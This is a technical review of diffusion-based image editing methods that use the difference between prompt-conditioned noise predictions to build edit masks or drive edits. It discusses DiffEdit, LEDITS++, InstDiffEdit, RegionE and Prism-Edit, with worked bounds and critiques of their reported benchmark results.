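$$\tilde y_t = M\,y_t + (1-M)\,x_t$$

Here $M$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. The stored latents lead back to nearly the original pixels, so the background barely changes. Guidance causes drift after inversion, and the replacement also keeps this drift from building up outside the mask, but it doesn't prevent drift inside the mask.

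Starting from inverted latents instead of random noise helps preserve the content inside the mask. Couairon and colleagues explain this with a bound on how far an edit can move from the original. If two denoising paths start from the same inverted latent, one under the empty prompt and one under the target prompt, the first leads back to the photograph. The second diverges from the first only because the two predictions differ, although the network can then amplify any existing gap between the paths.

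Let $K_2$ be the largest prediction difference at any noise level, averaged over images and prompts, and let $K_1$ limit how strongly the network amplifies a gap. If $\tau=\sigma_r/a_r$ is the ratio of noise to image at the starting level $r$, the expected distance between the photograph and the edit is at most

$$\frac{K_2\,\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+1}}\left(\tau+\sqrt{\tau^2+1}\right)^{K_1}$$

For SDEdit, which starts from random noise, the corresponding limit is $(C+1)\tau$, where $C$ bounds the size of a noise prediction. Couairon and colleagues estimated $C=1$, $K_1=3$ and $K_2=0.02$ from their own models. With these values, the limits at $\tau=1$, where noise and image have equal weight, are 0.20 for the inverted start and 2 for SDEdit. At $\tau=2$ they are 1.4 and 4. They cross near $\tau=3.5$, above which SDEdit has the lower limit.

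The bound covers inversion and denoising with conditional predictions, without a mask or guidance. Guidance at scale $s$ multiplies the bound by $s$, even if $K_1$ does not change. An upper bound also gives little information about the size of a typical edit. Couairon and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds don't guarantee smaller edits than SDEdit, but they did find smaller edits in experiments.

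The estimate of $K_2$ implies that the prediction difference is about 2% of the size of a noise prediction, so a 1% error in either prediction would be half as large as the difference. Averaging over ten noise draws reduces the random part of such errors but not the systematic part.

### How well the mask worked in 2022

Because there is a trade-off between matching the prompt and preserving the image, Couairon and colleagues compared whole curves of results. For diffusion methods, they produced these curves by varying the encoding ratio. In the first test, the methods had to turn an object of one class into an object of another in photographs from ImageNet. The researchers measured distance from the original with LPIPS, and realism and fit to the new class with CSFID, a version of FID computed class by class. Lower scores are better on both.

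DiffEdit computed its masks against the empty prompt to make the comparison fair to methods that don't use the original label. It had the best trade-off between CSFID and LPIPS, reaching about the same CSFID as SDEdit at a clearly lower LPIPS. FlexIT, which optimises an image to match the text in the features of CLIP and other networks, did not reach as good a CSFID at any setting.

Couairon and colleagues also tested the mask and the inversion separately. Each improved on SDEdit, and combining them worked better than either alone. In the example images, the mask kept backgrounds such as the sky from changing, while inversion preserved the pose and appearance of the object being edited. Only the mask's share of the improvement is due to the prediction difference.

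In DiffEdit, a threshold of 0.25 gave larger masks and a worse trade-off than the default of 0.5. A threshold of 0.75 gave masks so small that CSFID stopped improving at around 40, however high the encoding ratio was. With the default threshold, CSFID reached 23.6 at an encoding ratio of 80%.

The paper tests adding noise at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8 before computing the mask, and reports the best results at 0.6 and below. It explains that more noise makes it hard to identify what the photograph shows. The exact choice of 0.5 is therefore not critical, although it is close to the upper end of the range that works.

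The second test used pictures that Imagen, a text-to-image model, generated from prompts with interchangeable parts, such as a raccoon or a panda, a red shirt or a black jacket, and a beach or a garden. Each edit replaced one part of the prompt, which could be the background or a secondary object. DiffEdit again had the best trade-offs, ahead of SDEdit, FlexIT and Prompt-to-Prompt. The comparison with Prompt-to-Prompt is weak because Couairon and colleagues had to use an unofficial version and called those results temporary.

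On COCO photographs with more complex captions, DiffEdit had the best trade-off between CLIP score and LPIPS, but SDEdit reached a higher maximum CLIP score, and the two had similar FID. A mask that misses part of the region to change limits how well the result can match the prompt.

### When a source prompt helps

On the Imagen pictures, masks computed against the original caption gave better FID and CLIP scores than masks computed against the empty prompt. In one example, the edit changes "a bowl of fruits" to "a basket of fruits". With the empty prompt as baseline, only one of the two predictions uses the word "fruits". The word helps the network predict what is in the bowl, which is partly obscured by noise, so the predictions differ at the fruit even though the fruit should stay. With the original caption as baseline, both predictions use "fruits", so its effect mostly cancels, leaving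 the difference between a bowl and a basket.

The advantage disappeared on COCO, where the target prompts were captions from other photographs, chosen to resemble the original caption but contradict the picture. Many of these prompts describe the shared content in different words, and rewording can alter the prediction even where the picture doesn't need to change.

Couairon and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only the target prompts that changed at most 25% of the words in the original caption, which left 272 of about 50,000. On these, using the caption as the source prompt raised the CLIP score by 0.25 points, about as much as on the Imagen pictures. The result supports the explanation, but very few prompts were close enough to their captions to qualify. Editors can easily keep the wording parallel when they write both prompts, but they cannot count on any benefit from a caption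 taken from elsewhere.

### Objects that the mask misses or confuses

Couairon and colleagues show that DiffEdit has trouble adding an object to a smooth part of a picture, because the mask tends to cover an existing visual element instead. In one case, DiffEdit found no suitable place for a zebra. In some pictures with several similar objects, the mask included all of them when the prompt required changing only one. The method also failed to change a spatial relation between objects. They attribute that last failure to the generative model, since such models are known to handle positions and counting poorly.

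The difficulty with new objects is consistent with interpreting the difference as a shift in the estimated clean image. If a bird could appear anywhere in an empty sky, the network's best estimate is an average over all those places, so each place changes only slightly. The difference can then be largest at a cloud or branch that looks a little like a bird. Several similar objects cause a separate problem. In a bowl with several red apples, the prompt "a green apple" could plausibly apply to any of them, and the difference doesn't show which one to edit.

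*InstructEdit* (2023) addresses pictures with several objects and edits to only part of an object. It takes an instruction instead of the two captions and reports better masks than DiffEdit's.

### Comparing predictions with and without an instruction

In *Watch Your Steps*, Mirzaei, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues (2023) avoid the need for two matching captions. They start from InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion trained on pairs of pictures and instructions such as "make him old". It receives the original photograph as an extra input. At a single noise level, they predict the noise once with the instruction and once with an empty instruction, giving the network the clean photograph both times:

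$$R=\big|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,I,\text{instruction})-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,I,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $I$ is the original photograph, and $R$ is called the relevance map. The method limits outliers with a rule based on the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values), rescales the map to between 0 and 1, and applies a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

For ideal predictions, the signed difference would be proportional to the gradient of $\log p(\text{instruction}\mid x_t,I)$. Both predictions depend on the same photograph, so its existing content should largely cancel without a source caption. The noise hides the picture being edited, but the network also receives a clean copy, which may explain why the method can add 80% noise, a level at which DiffEdit's masks had already become worse. Mirzaei and colleagues give another reason for using this much noise. At high noise,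 the model determines the overall structure rather than fine details, so the map follows the outlines of whole regions.

Mirzaei and colleagues tested their method on 5,000 pictures from the InstructPix2Pix dataset. Its masked edits matched the requested change about as well as those of plain InstructPix2Pix, and stayed closer to the original pictures. DiffEdit did badly, even with captions of both the original and the desired picture. With only a caption of the desired picture, it hardly changed the originals, partly because it marked the wrong regions. They attribute DiffEdit's poor results to the captions, which were more complex than the class names and simple descriptions it handles well. Their own method also had an advantage, because the dataset comes from the same source as InstructPix2Pix's training examples.

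They also extended the mask to three-dimensional scenes. Maps from different camera views are not fully consistent, so they fitted one three-dimensional map to all of them. This averages predictions across views, which can reduce some of the noise in the signal, and they found the fitted map more accurate than any single map.

The relevance map measures where the instruction changes the model's prediction, which may not be where the user wanted the edit. Given a photograph of people with drinks and the instruction "change to a rosé", InstructPix2Pix turned the people's hair and the field behind them pink, and the map highlighted both. If the model associates "rosé" with pink scenery, the difference will be large there, and no threshold can recover the region the user meant. Given "add a cat", the map highlighted no particular place for a new animal, and the edit replaced a person and a dog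 with cats.

### Keeping a fixed share of positions

*LEDITS++* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) makes a mask from the prediction difference at every denoising step. It keeps the values whose magnitude is at or above a chosen quantile $\lambda$, without rescaling the map. With $\lambda=0.9$, for example, the mask keeps the largest tenth.

A quantile threshold makes the size of the mask predictable, and an editor can set it low for a change of style and high for a small object. But it always selects a region, such as the top tenth of the differences, however small or evenly spread they are, so it lacks even the limited protection that DiffEdit has against an irrelevant prompt.

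Brack and colleagues combine this mask with a second one from cross-attention, the layers that connect words to image positions. They add up the attention maps for the words of the edit prompt, threshold the sum at the same quantile and keep only the positions included in both masks. They consider the attention mask more closely tied to the prompt's meaning but much coarser, since it starts from a 16 by 16 grid. The difference, they say, generally captures outlines and object edges. It therefore adds detail within the region selected by the attention mask, a smaller role than it has in DiffEdit.

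They also apply the mask differently. DiffEdit pastes the original latent back outside the mask. LEDITS++ instead removes the guidance term there:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,M_{\text{attention}}\,M_{\text{difference}}\,\Delta\epsilon$$

Without any edit, the inversion reproduces the photograph exactly. When the region inside the mask changes, the unconditional prediction outside it can also change, because the network processes the whole picture. The background is therefore not guaranteed to stay the same, but a shadow or reflection can adapt to the new object. When the user asks for several edits at once, each gets its own mask and guidance term, which keeps the edits from interfering with one another.

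In the LEDITS++ paper's timing test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, LEDITS++ took 1.8 seconds per picture and DiffEdit took 27.7 seconds. Most of that speedup comes from a faster sampler and an inversion that needs less computation, so it is not evidence for a better mask.

### Masks from attention alone

*Towards Efficient Diffusion-Based Image Editing with Instant Attention Masks* (Zou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) finds the region to edit from attention maps instead of the prediction difference. Its method, InstDiffEdit, starts with the attention map of the prompt's start token, which reflects the meaning of the whole prompt but is noisy. It finds the word whose map is most similar to this one, then adds the maps that closely match that word's map and subtracts the dissimilar ones. It smooths the result and applies a threshold to get a mask. InstDiffEdit updates the mask at every denoising step,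 then repaints the final region with an inpainting model.

They compared the masks with ones marked by people. For each of the 200 pictures in their benchmark, a person marked the smallest area that the edit needed to change. The overlap score is the area that both masks share as a percentage of the area that either covers, so 100 means perfect agreement.

| Measure | DiffEdit | InstDiffEdit |
|---|---|---|
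| Overlap with the human mask (higher is better) | 33.0 | 56.2 |
| Average pixel change inside the human mask | 19.5% | 22.7% |
| Average pixel change outside it (lower is better) | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| LPIPS on ImageNet (lower is better) | 27.9 | 28.6 |
| CSFID on ImageNet (lower is better) | 70.9 | 65.1 |
| Seconds per picture | 64.0 | 10.8 |

Zou and colleagues chose the noise level and threshold for InstDiffEdit on the same 200 pictures, which favours their method. But the choice made little difference, since the lowest overlap across the nine settings they report was 49.6, still far above DiffEdit's 33.0. A stronger reservation is that DiffEdit's masks tend to be too large, which lowers the score but harms the edit less than missing the object does. A mask that contained the whole human-labelled region but was three times as large would also score 33. Zou and colleagues do show misses as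 well, including a mask that failed to represent a speedboat, which made the edit fail.

The other measures compare complete systems, since InstDiffEdit finishes with an inpainting model and DiffEdit does not. The times also depend heavily on the implementation. Couairon and colleagues reported about 10 seconds per picture for DiffEdit on older hardware. The test is good evidence that attention finds the object more accurately than a plain DiffEdit mask does. It does not test the combination in LEDITS++, which uses attention to select the region and the difference to refine its edges.

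### Editors that need no mask

Instruction-trained editors released in 2025, such as FLUX.1 Kontext, Qwen-Image-Edit and Step1X-Edit, take the original picture as an input and learn from training what to leave alone, so they need no mask from the user. *RegionE* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) still separates edited from unedited regions in these models to save computing time.

Their signal is not a difference between two prompts. All three editors are flow models. After a few ordinary denoising steps under the instruction, RegionE uses the predicted velocity $v$ to estimate the final picture in a single step:

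$$\hat{x}_0=x_t-t\,v$$

It then uses cosine similarity to compare this estimate with the original picture at each position. Positions with similarity above a threshold count as unedited, and the rest count as edited. A clean-up step then removes isolated specks and fills small holes. The early steps have to run normally because the velocity is unstable when the picture is almost pure noise.

The method works because the path from noise to image is nearly straight wherever the picture will stay the same, so one long step there gives almost the same result as many short ones. Chen and colleagues finish those regions in one step, spend the remaining steps on the edited regions, and run a few full steps at the end to smooth the joins. This made the three editors 2.1 to 2.6 times faster, with outputs close to those of the unaccelerated models.

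RegionE compares $\hat{x}_0(c)$ with the original image, whereas a difference mask compares it with $\hat{x}_0(\varnothing)$. Comparing with the original needs no second prediction and shows directly what is about to change. But it also counts blur and reconstruction errors as change, while these errors partly cancel in the difference between two predictions. A flow model could supply a difference mask as easily as a noise-predicting model, because the velocity difference and the difference in predicted noise differ only by a constant factor, which rescaling removes.

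These editors already leave large parts of a picture nearly unchanged, so they do not need such a mask for ordinary use, though they may still change the wrong parts. Chen and colleagues compared the accelerated outputs with each editor's own normal outputs, so an editor that wrongly repaints the background would still do well on their test. RegionE would classify that background as edited. InstructPix2Pix also takes the original picture as an input, and a difference mask still reduced its unwanted changes, because many of them were weak enough to fall below the threshold. A mask could help a newer editor in the same way if its unwanted changes are also weaker than the intended ones.

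## What the size of the difference says about objects and backgrounds

An edit mask reduces the prediction difference to a yes or no at each position, but some researchers have also studied the size of the difference. The squared difference, summed over noise levels, measures how much information a picture and a prompt share. A stronger claim is that the difference is large on objects and small on backgrounds and style.

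### The squared difference as information

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, start from how much a prompt helps a network predict noise. An ideal conditional prediction still leaves some error. No function of the noisy image and the prompt can be correlated with that error, because the network could have used the function to predict better. The prediction difference is one such function, so the average squared sizes add up as in Pythagoras' theorem:

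$$\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\Delta\epsilon\|^2$$

The average squared difference is therefore the amount by which the prompt reduces the squared error. Half of this reduction, summed over all noise levels, is the mutual information between images and prompts, which measures how much one tells about the other on average. *MMG* (2025) builds a later estimator on the same argument. For a single image $x_0$ and prompt $c$, Kong and colleagues define

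$$i(x_0;c)=\frac{1}{2}\int\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\|\Delta\epsilon\|^2\big]\,d\alpha,\qquad \alpha=\log\frac{a_t^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

A squared length is a sum over positions, so the total splits into a contribution from each position $j$, none of them negative:

$$i_j(x_0;c)=\frac{1}{2}\int\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[(\Delta\epsilon)_j^2\big]\,d\alpha$$

Including the rest of the caption in both predictions makes it possible to measure the effect of one word. For example, the difference between the predictions for "a person holding an umbrella" and "a person holding an" shows what "umbrella" adds in that context.

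The reduction in squared error has the same average. For one image, it gives $\log p(x_0\mid c)-\log p(x_0)$, which is negative when the prompt makes the picture less probable. Kong and colleagues generally prefer the squared difference because it varies less from one noise draw to the next. But the squared difference can't be negative, so it can't show that a prompt makes the picture less probable. This is a limitation in editing, where the target prompt usually contradicts the photograph.

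Suppose that at one position the source and target classes are Gaussians with means $d=2$ apart and variance $s^2=0.25$. Half the squared difference between the two prompts' predictions, summed over noise levels, is $d^2/(2s^2)=8$ nats for every image. The log-likelihood ratio of target to source, however, is +8 for an image at the target mean and −8 for one at the source mean. A large squared difference therefore shows that the two prompts imply very different content at that position, but not which prompt the image fits.

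These identities hold only for ideal predictions. Errors in a trained network can raise or lower the estimate, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true information. *RFMI* (2025) makes the same point about its version for flow models.

### Testing the information estimates

Kong and colleagues first used the total to test how well captions fit pictures. The ARO benchmark pairs each picture with its true caption and one or more altered captions. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to compute the squared difference for each caption and picked the caption with the highest value. They compared the results with two baselines. One was OpenCLIP, an image-text matching network with the same text encoder, and the other was an earlier method that compares how well Stable Diffusion predicts the noise under each caption.

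| ARO test | Chance | OpenCLIP | Noise-prediction error | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 50.0% | 64.6% | 62.9% | 72.0% |
| Relations | 50.0% | 51.4% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| Word order, COCO | 20.0% | 32.8% | 23.5% | 40.1% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20.0% | 40.5% | 33.2% | 49.3% |

Some of this gain may come from the captions alone. An odd caption might move the prediction less than a natural one whatever the picture shows, and the squared difference would then favour the natural caption. The results for individual relations are consistent with this. Accuracy was 84.1% for "wearing", where swapping the two things often gives an absurd caption such as "a shirt wearing a man". It was no better than guessing for "to the left of" (51.2%) and "to the right of" (49.3%), where both orders usually make sense.

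The maps of individual positions found objects reasonably well. On 6,927 combinations of a COCO picture and an object named in its caption, the information maps averaged 33.2 out of 100 for overlap with the true outlines, compared with 34.9 for cross-attention maps and 14.9 for marking the whole picture. Combining attention with the information-based process raised the score to 42.7. Kong and colleagues chose the best threshold for each method after seeing the results, so all these scores are somewhat inflated.

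Among the errors, faces and edges scored higher than the rest of an object. A vapour trail scored high for "airplane" even though it lies outside the aircraft, because it is good evidence that an aircraft is there. In another picture, "airplane" scored very low because the caption already contained "turboprop". The difference can therefore be large in the background and small on an object, depending on what else the prompt mentions.

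In the test most relevant to editing, Kong and colleagues encoded real photographs as noise using their captions, then regenerated them with one word deleted from the caption. The information carried by that word predicted the total change in the picture much better than attention did. For example, deleting "bed" from a caption about a woman in a hospital changed the picture little, as the word's low information score predicted, although attention highlighted the bed.

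A low score reliably indicated a small change, but a high score was less useful for locating the change, because a small change in the first step sometimes altered the whole picture by the end. Information and attention both matched the changed positions well when the change stayed local and poorly when it spread.

### The claim about objects and backgrounds

Researchers had already noticed that the size of the difference varies across a picture. Shen, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Spatial Inconsistency in Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, measured it in generated pictures of "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse". The differences were largest on the astronaut and smaller in the sky and ground, while the unconditional scores varied much less between regions. The researchers treated the imbalance as a defect, and their method uses attention maps to divide the picture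 into regions, then rescales the guidance to a similar strength in each. But the prompt mentions neither sky nor ground, so this example can't show whether the differences were larger on the astronaut because it is an object or because the prompt names it.

*SEGA* (2023) keeps only the largest values of the difference between the predictions for a concept prompt and the empty prompt. The largest 1% to 5% were enough to add a concept such as glasses or a beard. In a user study on ten facial attributes, 95% of such edits succeeded. Changing the style of a whole picture needed about the largest 10%.

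Jeong and colleagues base their Semantic Scale Hypothesis on observations like these. It holds that large differences between target and source predictions correspond to objects and structural edits, while small ones correspond to backgrounds and style. This would explain why editing methods often fail to move an owl from the wild to a school, since the signal for the new surroundings is too weak. Jeong and colleagues' method, Prism-Edit, strengthens that signal.

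SEGA's result on style only partly fits the hypothesis. As expected, a style edit had to change more positions than an object edit, but it still needed only the 10% of positions with the largest differences.

A better test of the hypothesis keeps the picture fixed and changes the prompt. Jeong and colleagues edited a picture of a wooden house with two prompts, one for a stone castle and one for a house in an autumn forest. The differences were larger in the house than in its surroundings both times, and this held when they replaced DDIM inversion with a more accurate method. This is evidence that the size of the difference depends on the picture's content as well as the prompt. A mask that keeps the largest differences would therefore wrongly select the house when the prompt asks for a new forest.

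### Does certainty make the difference large?

Jeong and colleagues attribute the pattern to how certain the model's estimate of the clean image is. In their account, an object has a recognisable form, so the estimate is fairly certain, and a new prompt changes it sharply. A smooth background could have many clean versions, so the same new prompt changes the estimate less.

They support this with a bound. Suppose that, given the noisy image, the clean image has a Gaussian distribution under each prompt, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for both. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and let $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, which are its variances in the most and least certain directions. Then, with the image weight $a_t$ set to 1,

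$$\frac{2\lambda_{\min}}{\sigma_t^2}D\;\le\;\|\Delta\epsilon\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\lambda_{\max}}{\sigma_t^2}D$$

When the covariances differ, the general version subtracts a term for the mismatch from $2D$.

The bound is correct but doesn't support the explanation. With a single variance $V$ and a shift $\Delta\mu$ between the two estimates, $D=\Delta\mu^2/(2V)$. The variance then cancels in the bound, leaving $\|\Delta\epsilon\|^2=\Delta\mu^2/\sigma_t^2$. This is only the known link between the prediction difference and the shift in the clean image, and it doesn't show whether greater certainty makes the shift larger.

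We can answer that question for a simple case with the one-dimensional formula $|\Delta\epsilon|=d\sigma/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. In the table below, the class means are 2 apart in every row, and the third column is the variance that remains once the noisy image is known.

| Variance within each class | Noise $\sigma$ | Remaining variance | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
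| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

The first two rows support Jeong and colleagues, because the tighter class gives both more certainty and a larger difference. The last row has by far the most certainty, yet its difference is less than half the largest. In that row, the image is visible enough through the noise to largely determine the model's estimate, so the prompt changes it little. Greater certainty can therefore shrink the difference when it comes from a clear view of the image rather than from a narrow class.

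Summed over all noise levels, the difference is much larger for the narrow class, at 8 nats against 0.5, but the gap can be much smaller at any one level. Prism-Edit builds its map between steps 900 and 800 of 1,000, where Stable Diffusion's noise is about 5 to 8 times as strong as the image. With $\sigma=6$ and $d=2$, a class variance of 0.25 gives a difference of 0.33 and a variance of 1 gives 0.32. Stable Diffusion scales its latents to a variance of about 1, so variation within a class can hardly explain a strong contrast between single positions at this noise level. It could matter more for broad patterns, in which many positions vary together.

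A simpler explanation, also consistent with the formula, is that $d$ itself is smaller in backgrounds. The phrase "in a school" doesn't determine what appears at any given position, so the average over possible schools may differ little from the average over possible woods. Replacing a dog with "a cat" narrows down what should appear where the dog's head is.

In Jeong and colleagues' derivation, the average squared difference is $\sigma_t^2$ times the Fisher divergence between the two prompts' distributions, which is the average squared difference between their scores. They also describe the squared difference as proportional to the local density of Fisher information, but that is a different quantity. The Fisher divergence measures how much the predictions differ between the two prompts, so a region full of detail can have a low value if the model predicts the same detail for both.

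The size of the difference depends on the noise level in trained models too. In *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026), the typical size of the difference between conditional and unconditional predictions fell from 0.27 near pure noise to 0.043 as the class became identifiable from the noisy image. *Semantic Granularity Navigation in Image Editing* (2026) maps the difference for turning a round cake into a square one. The difference was entangled with texture at low noise and could not change the cake's shape, while at high noise it was coarse and the background drifted.

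Memorization can also make the difference large. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the size of the difference to detect prompts that make a model reproduce training pictures. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026), detectors based on size work only where the log-probability is about equally curved in all directions, which is the case at high noise. Prism-Edit also builds its map at high noise. Comparing positions only within one picture removes an increase that memorization causes across the whole picture, but not one confined to the memorized part.

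### How Prism-Edit separates the layers

Prism-Edit needs no training. It sorts positions into layers as follows:

1. At several noise levels between steps 900 and 800, predict the noise under the source and target prompts and subtract.
2. Average the size of the difference at each position.
3. Convert each average to a z-score by subtracting the mean over the picture and dividing by the standard deviation.
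4. Treat positions at 3.0 or more as the object core, and positions below 0.6 as background and style.

Jeong and colleagues avoid the values in between because edits restricted to them mixed object, background and texture.

The user has to say whether the edit concerns an object or the background. At each denoising step, the default mode computes fresh z-scores from the current difference, sets $W$ to 1 in the chosen layer and 0 elsewhere, and uses

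$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\text{source})+\gamma\,W\,\Delta\epsilon$$

Each layer has its own guidance scale $\gamma$. With DDIM inversion, the scale is 7.5 for objects and 30 for backgrounds. The larger scale strengthens the background signal, while the z-scores only select positions.

The published pseudocode uses the map from the early steps only to build an optional mask. The mask covers positions with values of 0.6 or more for an object edit, and the remaining positions for a background edit. The pseudocode then fills small holes in the mask and restores the source latent everywhere outside it, much as DiffEdit does. The mask can also exclude the core for edits that must preserve an object's identity.

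A z-score threshold of 3.0 is very strict because, by Cantelli's inequality, at most a tenth of the values in any map can lie three or more standard deviations above the mean. If an object fills a quarter of the picture, with the same difference at every position and none elsewhere, its z-score is only 1.73, so no position counts as object core. Differences in real objects are uneven, and the threshold picks out their peaks. An object edit in the default mode therefore starts from a small part of the picture, and the network has to spread the change to the rest of the object.

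Jeong and colleagues say that the thresholds need no adjustment for individual pictures or prompts. But the thresholds do change with the editing method that Prism-Edit is added to, even when the diffusion model is the same. The upper limit for the background is 0.4 with DDIM inversion, 0.6 with LEDITS++, 1.0 with Prompt-to-Prompt and 2.0 with Plug-and-Play, which copies internal features from the source image. At 2.0, the "background" includes most of the middle range that Jeong and colleagues found to be mixed. This much variation suggests that the size of the difference has no fixed meaning.

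### How well Prism-Edit works

One test turned summer landscapes into winter ones and horses into zebras. It used both DDIM inversion and DDPM inversion, which records the random noise that a sampler would need to reproduce the photograph. In the table, each pair of numbers shows the result without Prism-Edit, then with it. Both measures are multiplied by 100.

| Edit | Inversion | Source prompt | LPIPS (lower is closer to the original) | CLIP similarity (higher is better) |
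|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer to winter | DDIM | Empty | 58.99 → 36.75 | 23.15 → 21.53 |
| Summer to winter | DDIM | Description | 62.76 → 28.39 | 25.77 → 22.18 |
| Summer to winter | DDPM | Empty | 33.50 → 33.42 | 21.26 → 21.59 |
| Summer to winter | DDPM | Description | 39.56 → 28.52 | 22.03 → 21.29 |
| Horse to zebra | DDIM | Empty | 62.30 → 30.94 | 20.43 → 21.26 |
| Horse to zebra | DDIM | Description | 72.50 → 56.51 | 30.00 → 30.65 |
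| Horse to zebra | DDPM | Empty | 29.77 → 25.92 | 28.54 → 28.44 |
| Horse to zebra | DDPM | Description | 29.65 → 27.66 | 28.55 → 28.54 |

LPIPS fell in every row, so the results stayed closer to the originals. The biggest improvement for horses, from 62.30 to 30.94, is weaker evidence than its size suggests. CLIP similarity in that row is about 21, compared with 28 to 31 in the other zebra rows, so many of those edits probably didn't produce a convincing zebra with or without Prism-Edit. The next row down is better evidence because the edits matched the prompt well, though LPIPS fell less. For the landscapes, a change of season should affect most of the picture, so a lower LPIPS can mean that the result looks less like winter. The fall in CLIP similarity from 25.77 to 22.18 suggests that this happened.

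Prism-Edit added much less to DDPM inversion, which already preserved the originals fairly well.

Jeong and colleagues also tested the method on Wild-TI2I, a set of pictures with editing prompts, which they split into background edits and object edits. For background edits they report a new measure, DINO similarity divided by SSIM, meant to reward keeping the object while changing the background.

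| Editing method | Background edits: CLIP | Background edits: DINO/SSIM | Object edits: CLIP | Object edits: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-and-Play | 0.315 → 0.320 | 1.22 → 1.76 | 0.300 → 0.293 | 0.555 → 0.695 |
| DDIM inversion | 0.328 → 0.319 | 0.98 → 1.07 | 0.310 → 0.300 | 0.459 → 0.694 |
| DDPM inversion | 0.305 → 0.309 | 1.03 → 1.16 | 0.297 → 0.290 | 0.772 → 0.772 |
| LEDITS++ | 0.212 → 0.215 | 1.03 → 1.23 | 0.261 → 0.263 | 0.691 → 0.750 |

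On object edits, Prism-Edit preserved structure better with three of the four methods, but the results usually matched the prompt slightly less well. On ImageNet-R-TI2I, a similar benchmark, DINO/SSIM rose for all five methods tested and CLIP similarity fell for four. Jeong and colleagues argue that CLIP favours edits that alter the whole picture. This explanation is plausible, but the same results would also be expected if Prism-Edit made weaker edits.

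The ratio is a poor measure of success because it rises whenever SSIM falls, even if the background changes into something nobody asked for. In the paper's own example of a sheep placed in a jungle, raising ordinary guidance from 2 to 10 increased the ratio from 0.997 to 1.232, although DINO similarity to the original fell from 0.866 to 0.762. Prism-Edit's ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.249, even though it kept the sheep much better, with a DINO similarity of 0.863. Its SSIM was also higher, at 0.691 against 0.619 for ordinary guidance at 10.

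In the direct comparison on 30 object and background edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Prism-Edit had an average CLIP similarity of 0.2359, against 0.2298 for DiffEdit. The gap of 0.006 is smaller than some of the losses that Jeong and colleagues accept for better preservation, and the comparison includes no preservation score. In their example pictures, DiffEdit barely changed a room when prompted for a library or a street when prompted for snow, while Prism-Edit changed both. These examples are stronger evidence for amplifying weak differences than the average is.

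### Do the layers match objects and backgrounds?

Jeong and colleagues chose the early window by comparing maps with the outlines of people in 50 COCO photographs. The map from steps 900 to 800 covered 96% of the person on average, but its average overlap score was only 0.27 out of 1. In a photograph with both of these values, the marked area would be about 3.6 times the size of the person, and the person would fill only about 27% of it.

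They defend the loose fit as leaving room for a new pose or shape. A loose mask is reasonable for editing, but it is weak evidence that large differences mean objects. A mask of the whole photograph would cover 100% of the person, and the test doesn't include that baseline. The choice of window is also less clear than they suggest, because steps 300 to 200 covered 95.7% with a slightly better overlap of 0.273.

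The paper describes another experiment as causal evidence. Applying guidance only where the difference was large changed the type of object, while applying it only where the difference was small changed the background and style. The example pictures show these effects cleanly separated. However, applying guidance only inside a hand-drawn outline of the object would produce much the same result, because guidance there mainly changes the object. The experiment shows that the size of the difference can usefully locate the two regions in these pictures, but not that it encodes a type of meaning.

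Pictures without a clear object suggest that the size of the difference follows local structure more than the distinction between object and background. The difference was large at sharp features such as the horizon in an ocean scene, and along the veins in marble. Editing the veins with a prompt for an object sometimes made them look three-dimensional.

Detailed backgrounds cause problems for the same reason. Jeong and colleagues turned 100 photographs of birds into wooden carvings, and in dense foliage the wood texture sometimes spread into the leaves. The optional mask prevented this in their examples. It raised SSIM from 0.679 to 0.690 but lowered CLIP similarity from 0.239 to 0.213. In one edit without the mask, the model also added a base under a seagull, presumably because carvings often stand on one. Because the model associated the base with "wooden carving", neither the size nor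 the position of the difference could show that the user didn't want it.

Jeong and colleagues note that the theory assumes Gaussian distributions, the user must specify the kind of edit, the thresholds are heuristic, and the benefit depends on the underlying diffusion model. They also report that the method fails on very smooth, uniform images, such as flat fields of colour. These images have almost no structure to separate, so the method either changes almost nothing or shifts the whole picture evenly.

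## Using the difference itself as the edit

Masking methods use the prediction difference only to decide where an edit may happen. Other methods use the difference as the edit. They add noise to the picture, subtract one prediction from another, move the picture a small step in the direction of the difference, and repeat. Without a mask, only the subtraction limits the change, so the edit depends on how much of the unwanted content cancels.

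### Score distillation and its residual

Poole, Jain and colleagues introduced score distillation in *DreamFusion* (2022), which makes three-dimensional objects with an ordinary text-to-image model. The same procedure works on a single picture $y$. At each step, the program adds fresh noise $\epsilon$ at a random level to get $y_t=a_ty+\sigma_t\epsilon$. The model predicts the noise under the prompt with guidance, and the program subtracts the noise that it actually added:

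$$\nabla_y L=w(t)\,\big[\tilde\epsilon(y_t,t,c)-\epsilon\big]$$

Here $w(t)$ weights the noise levels. Writing out the guided prediction splits the bracket in two:

$$\tilde\epsilon-\epsilon=\big[\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,\varnothing)-\epsilon\big]+s\,\Delta\epsilon$$

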